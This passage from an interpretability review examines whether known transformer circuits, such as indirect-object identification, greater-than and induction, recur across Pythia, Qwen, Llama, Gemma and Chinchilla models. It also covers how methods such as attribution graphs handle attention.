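- Induction and duplicate-token heads, as a share of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads.

The share for the answer step stayed above 70%, and the other shares were generally above 50%. This held for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and throughout training once the circuit had formed. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

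This is good evidence that roles and wiring recur within the Pythia family, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms. A share of 50% means half of a step's effect comes from heads that don't fit the description. The requirements for the earliest step were loose, because a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, although the researchers also inspected the heads' attention. The Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that models from other developers work the same way.

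The algorithm persisted more reliably than the roles of individual heads. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, 5.9, lost that behaviour just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance remained stable through such changes. A list of head numbers can therefore go out of date if training continues, even for the same model.

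Copy suppression works against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helps in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues found that the Pythia heads receive strong predictions of both names and suppress the one that has occurred more often, "John". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* later listed some heads in Pythia-160M that lower the prediction of the right name and others that lower the prediction of the wrong one, so both effects can occur in the same model.

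Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. For indirect objects, the correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.72. Larger models had more heads in each role, but the heads weren't more specialised. The types of head in the 26-head circuit therefore carried over better than its size did.

### Llama, Gemma and Qwen

The evidence from other model families is less detailed. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for name movers and S-inhibition heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE by screening heads for the expected attention patterns. Every model had candidates. One head in Pythia had a selectivity score of about 20, while the best heads in the other two models scored about 4 and 8. But a head can have the right attention pattern without being responsible for the behaviour, so these results are evidence that such heads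 exist but not that they play the expected role.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, used ablation instead, on three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Destroying 80% of the logit difference required ablating two to five heads in the Pythia models, but only one in each Qwen model. Venkatesh attributes this to Qwen's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

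In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in layer 0, and it seems at least as likely that a head this early may instead do general processing that every later layer needs. Ablating all the layer 0 heads in these models also cut accuracy on unrelated factual questions by 97% and 93%. Venkatesh's control, a random head from the middle layers, can't rule out this explanation. Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data and much else, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The experiment shows that Qwen depends on these heads, but not that it has a compact version of the GPT-2 circuit.

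In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) argues that head-level tracing has not generalised to larger models, and that researchers should look for structure that depends less on one model's weights. The argument draws on evolutionary genetics, where the wiring of a gene network can change while its function stays the same. Schiffman therefore looked for a "core", a small set of directions in the residual stream that is both necessary and sufficient for a task.

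The method looks for directions that both vary between prompts and affect the answer. If the rows of $H$ are the activations on each prompt, with their average subtracted, and the rows of $J$ are the gradients of the answer with respect to those activations, the directions come from the singular value decomposition

$$HJ^T = U\Sigma V^T$$

A large singular value means that a pattern of activity is both strong and important to the output. Projecting the activations onto the patterns with the largest singular values gives the core.

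Schiffman applied this to GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Flipping a core at the final token alone could reverse the answer, but removing it left the behaviour mostly intact. Adding a core at the second mention of the subject gave a pair that passed both tests. The pair had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, depending on the model. Keeping only these directions preserved the choice between names almost perfectly on new names and sentence frames. Flipping either core reversed the choice, and removing both brought it close to chance.

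The first core lay between 25% and 50% of the way through the layers, and the second between 72% and 88%. In a 12-layer model, these would be roughly layers 3 to 6 and 9 to 10. This fits GPT-2 small, where the induction heads write at the second "John" in layers 5 and 6 and the name movers read the result in layers 9 and 10.

The task partly determines the two locations. Schiffman's paired prompts differ only in which name is repeated, and the model answers at the final token, so any left-to-right transformer must carry information from the repeated name to the final token. The link between the cores is more informative. Schiffman fitted a linear map that predicts how the second core changes when the first one does. A model's own map explained 77% of that change on average. Another model's map explained 60% after Schiffman aligned the two models' activations, and none when the alignment was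 shuffled.

This result is the best evidence that part of the indirect-object mechanism extends to recent models from several developers. The sequence of stages carries over, and the relation between the stages is similar. Schiffman didn't identify heads that play the roles of S-inhibition heads or name movers in Llama, Gemma or Qwen, so these models may implement the stages differently from GPT-2 small.

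### One task can have several circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit carries over to other sentences in the same model, which is worth knowing before asking whether the whole circuit carries over to another model. They made variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For indirect objects, for example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested each circuit on related variants.

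| Task | Pairs where both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a named box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Circuits for repeated sequences, the task that induction heads perform, transferred every time. Indirect-object circuits transferred in both directions in only 3 of 21 cases, and never in GPT-2 small.

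This counts against the premise that each task has a single mechanism, but the circuits weren't entirely different. A harder variant's circuit may contain the simpler variant's circuit plus extra parts, which would produce transfer in one direction. Nainani and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated the indirect object's name and found the original heads with added connections. Even the pairs where transfer failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections each time, so this overlap means that about 62% of each circuit's connections were also in the other, compared with about 5% for two random selections of that size.

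A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit found in a larger model is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues combined addition and the box task into one dataset and searched for a single circuit in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks need different parts of the model.

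*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the indirect-object circuits clustered by sentence format. On the same task, the multilingual model mGPT used some signals shared across languages and some specific to one language. Since GPT-2 small already has several versions of the indirect-object circuit, it makes little sense to ask whether a single such circuit exists in Llama.

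### The methods at 70 billion parameters

The methods have carried over further than any particular circuit. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied them to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how the model gives the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. Small models can't do this task. On a standard test, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version 26%, about the same as guessing.

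The researchers measured each component's direct contribution to the right letter and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) provided 80% of the positive contribution. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into another, the model mostly gave the first prompt's answer. So even in a large model, the components that contribute most directly to the answer can be a small fraction of the whole.

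Some of the heads also had familiar roles. "Correct letter" heads attend from the final position to the label of the right answer and copy it, much as name movers copy a name. "Content gatherer" heads help direct that attention by carrying information from the text of the right answer into the correct letter heads' queries. Merullo and colleagues took the name "content gatherer" from this study. As in the indirect-object circuit, some heads influence where others attend, and the second group copies what it attends to. However, Lieberum and colleagues studied a different task and tested only parts of their circuit diagram.

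In the large model, as in GPT-2 small, it was harder to work out what information the heads use than to find how they are connected. For the correct letter heads, three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to reproduce their attention on ordinary questions. These dimensions seemed to encode a label's place in the list, such as "second item". When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the same dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the heads must also use something more specific to the usual letters.

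Testing heads one at a time can miss a mechanism in newer models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B read labels from examples in the prompt. Qwen had two identifiable heads that supplied the query, while the other two models spread this job over many heads. In Llama, ablating any one of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 changed the result by at most 0.12 nats, and for 271 of them the change was 0.03 or less, although groups of these heads had strong effects together.

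### Greater-than: the division of labour recurs

Merullo and colleagues also traced the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 medium, using 200 prompts. As in GPT-2 small, attention heads bring the start year to the final position, and MLP layers do most of the comparison. In both models, several of these heads are induction heads.

The circuit contains nine of the 24 MLP layers, while the one in GPT-2 small contains four of 12. The greater-than comparison still involves several layers in the second half of the model, with earlier ones feeding later ones. This suggests that the roles and wiring carry over, though only to a closely related model about three times the size.

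Tigges and colleagues followed the greater-than task in the Pythia models. All models with at least 160 million parameters learned it at about the same rate, soon after induction heads appeared. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.90, the highest of their four tasks. Successor heads emerged at about the same time, but their successor behaviour later weakened while performance on the task held steady. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have come to do more of the computation. Or the task may never have depended much on successor heads, which would fit GPT-2 small, where MLP layers make the comparison.

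Neither study looked inside the MLP layers, so they don't show whether the operation is again spread over many neurons. Tigges and colleagues left neurons out because researchers know too little about how neuron behaviour generalises. There is still good reason to expect that the operation is spread out, because a single neuron can't move the cutoff in any ordinary MLP layer, however large the model. Only measurements would show how many neurons a larger model needs and whether they form a lookup table.

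Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Tigges and colleagues repeated the test in which GPT-2 small did almost as well without ordered representations of numbers. The helix that explains addition in GPT-J suggests that a larger model can use the geometry of numbers, but addition is a different operation from ruling out every year before 1733. Models that split numbers into tokens differently would also face a different version of the task, because "17" and "32" may not be the units they compare.

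### Docstrings: no direct replication to weigh

None of these studies of larger models includes the docstring task, so they provide no direct evidence on whether its four steps recur. The most similar task is the one about boxes, where the model also has to use one item in a list to retrieve another. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues found that the circuit for the first item in the list scored 0.93 on that item but only 0.27 on the eighth. So a circuit that retrieves an item from a short list may not work on a long one, which would be worth testing on docstrings with more arguments.

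The idea that one head can do several jobs has more support. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that one of the leading name-mover candidates in OLMo 1B and the leading one in OLMoE also belong to those models' induction circuits. The names given to heads can also mislead in other ways. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that, in Llama-3.2-3B, heads with high induction scores kept other heads from reading the labels in the examples. Ablating 16 of these high-scoring heads shifted the label-reading heads' attention from an idle position to the labels.

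### From heads to features

Some of these difficulties come from using whole heads and layers as units. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, use features instead. To build one, researchers replace the MLP layers with a trained substitute, like the one Goodfire used for the greater-than task. They then run a single prompt and trace how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Attention heads are part of the connections between features at different positions rather than separate nodes. Extra nodes represent what the substitute fails to reproduce.

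This eases several problems in the earlier studies. A neuron or head with several unrelated functions no longer has to be a single node. The graph includes the MLP layers, which the indirect-object study left unexplained. Each graph describes one prompt, so it doesn't average over sentences that the model handles differently, but researchers then have to work out which findings hold across prompts.

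But the first version held each head's attention pattern fixed at its values on that prompt, so the head's output became a weighted sum of its inputs. This makes contributions easy to trace, but it removes every effect that works by changing where a head attends.

How much a graph would leave out differs between the four circuits. For "The Dursleys", it could show that the earlier "leys" contributes to predicting "leys" again, but not how the previous-token head made the induction head attend there. For the Mary-and-John sentence, it could show that the earlier "Mary" contributes to predicting "Mary", but not why the model chose "Mary" over "John", because it would omit the S-inhibition heads' main effect, which is on the name movers' queries. The docstring circuit also relies on matching queries to keys. The graph would leave out the least of the greater-than circuit, because that circuit's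 main computation happens in the MLP layers after the heads have fetched the year.

Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to attention. If the stream at positions $i$ and $j$ is a sum of features, $x_i = \sum_a f_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b$, then the attention score between them, before the softmax, splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a^T W_Q^T W_K\, g_b$$

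A large positive term means the head attends from $i$ to $j$ partly because feature $a$ is present at one position and feature $b$ at the other. In the Dursley example, the two features might be "the current token is *urs*" and "the previous token was *urs*".

The prompt-by-prompt tracing in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* has a similar aim, but it keeps heads as nodes and labels each connection with the signal that drives attention. For indirect objects, Wang and colleagues had concentrated on the name movers' queries, but the new traces show that the keys also carry useful information. When the indirect object comes after the subject, four heads mark it as the second item in a parallel pair. This mark is present before either name repeats, so it can't identify the answer by itself, but a later query can match it. This result also fits Kissane and colleagues'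 finding that the position signal depends heavily on the word "and".
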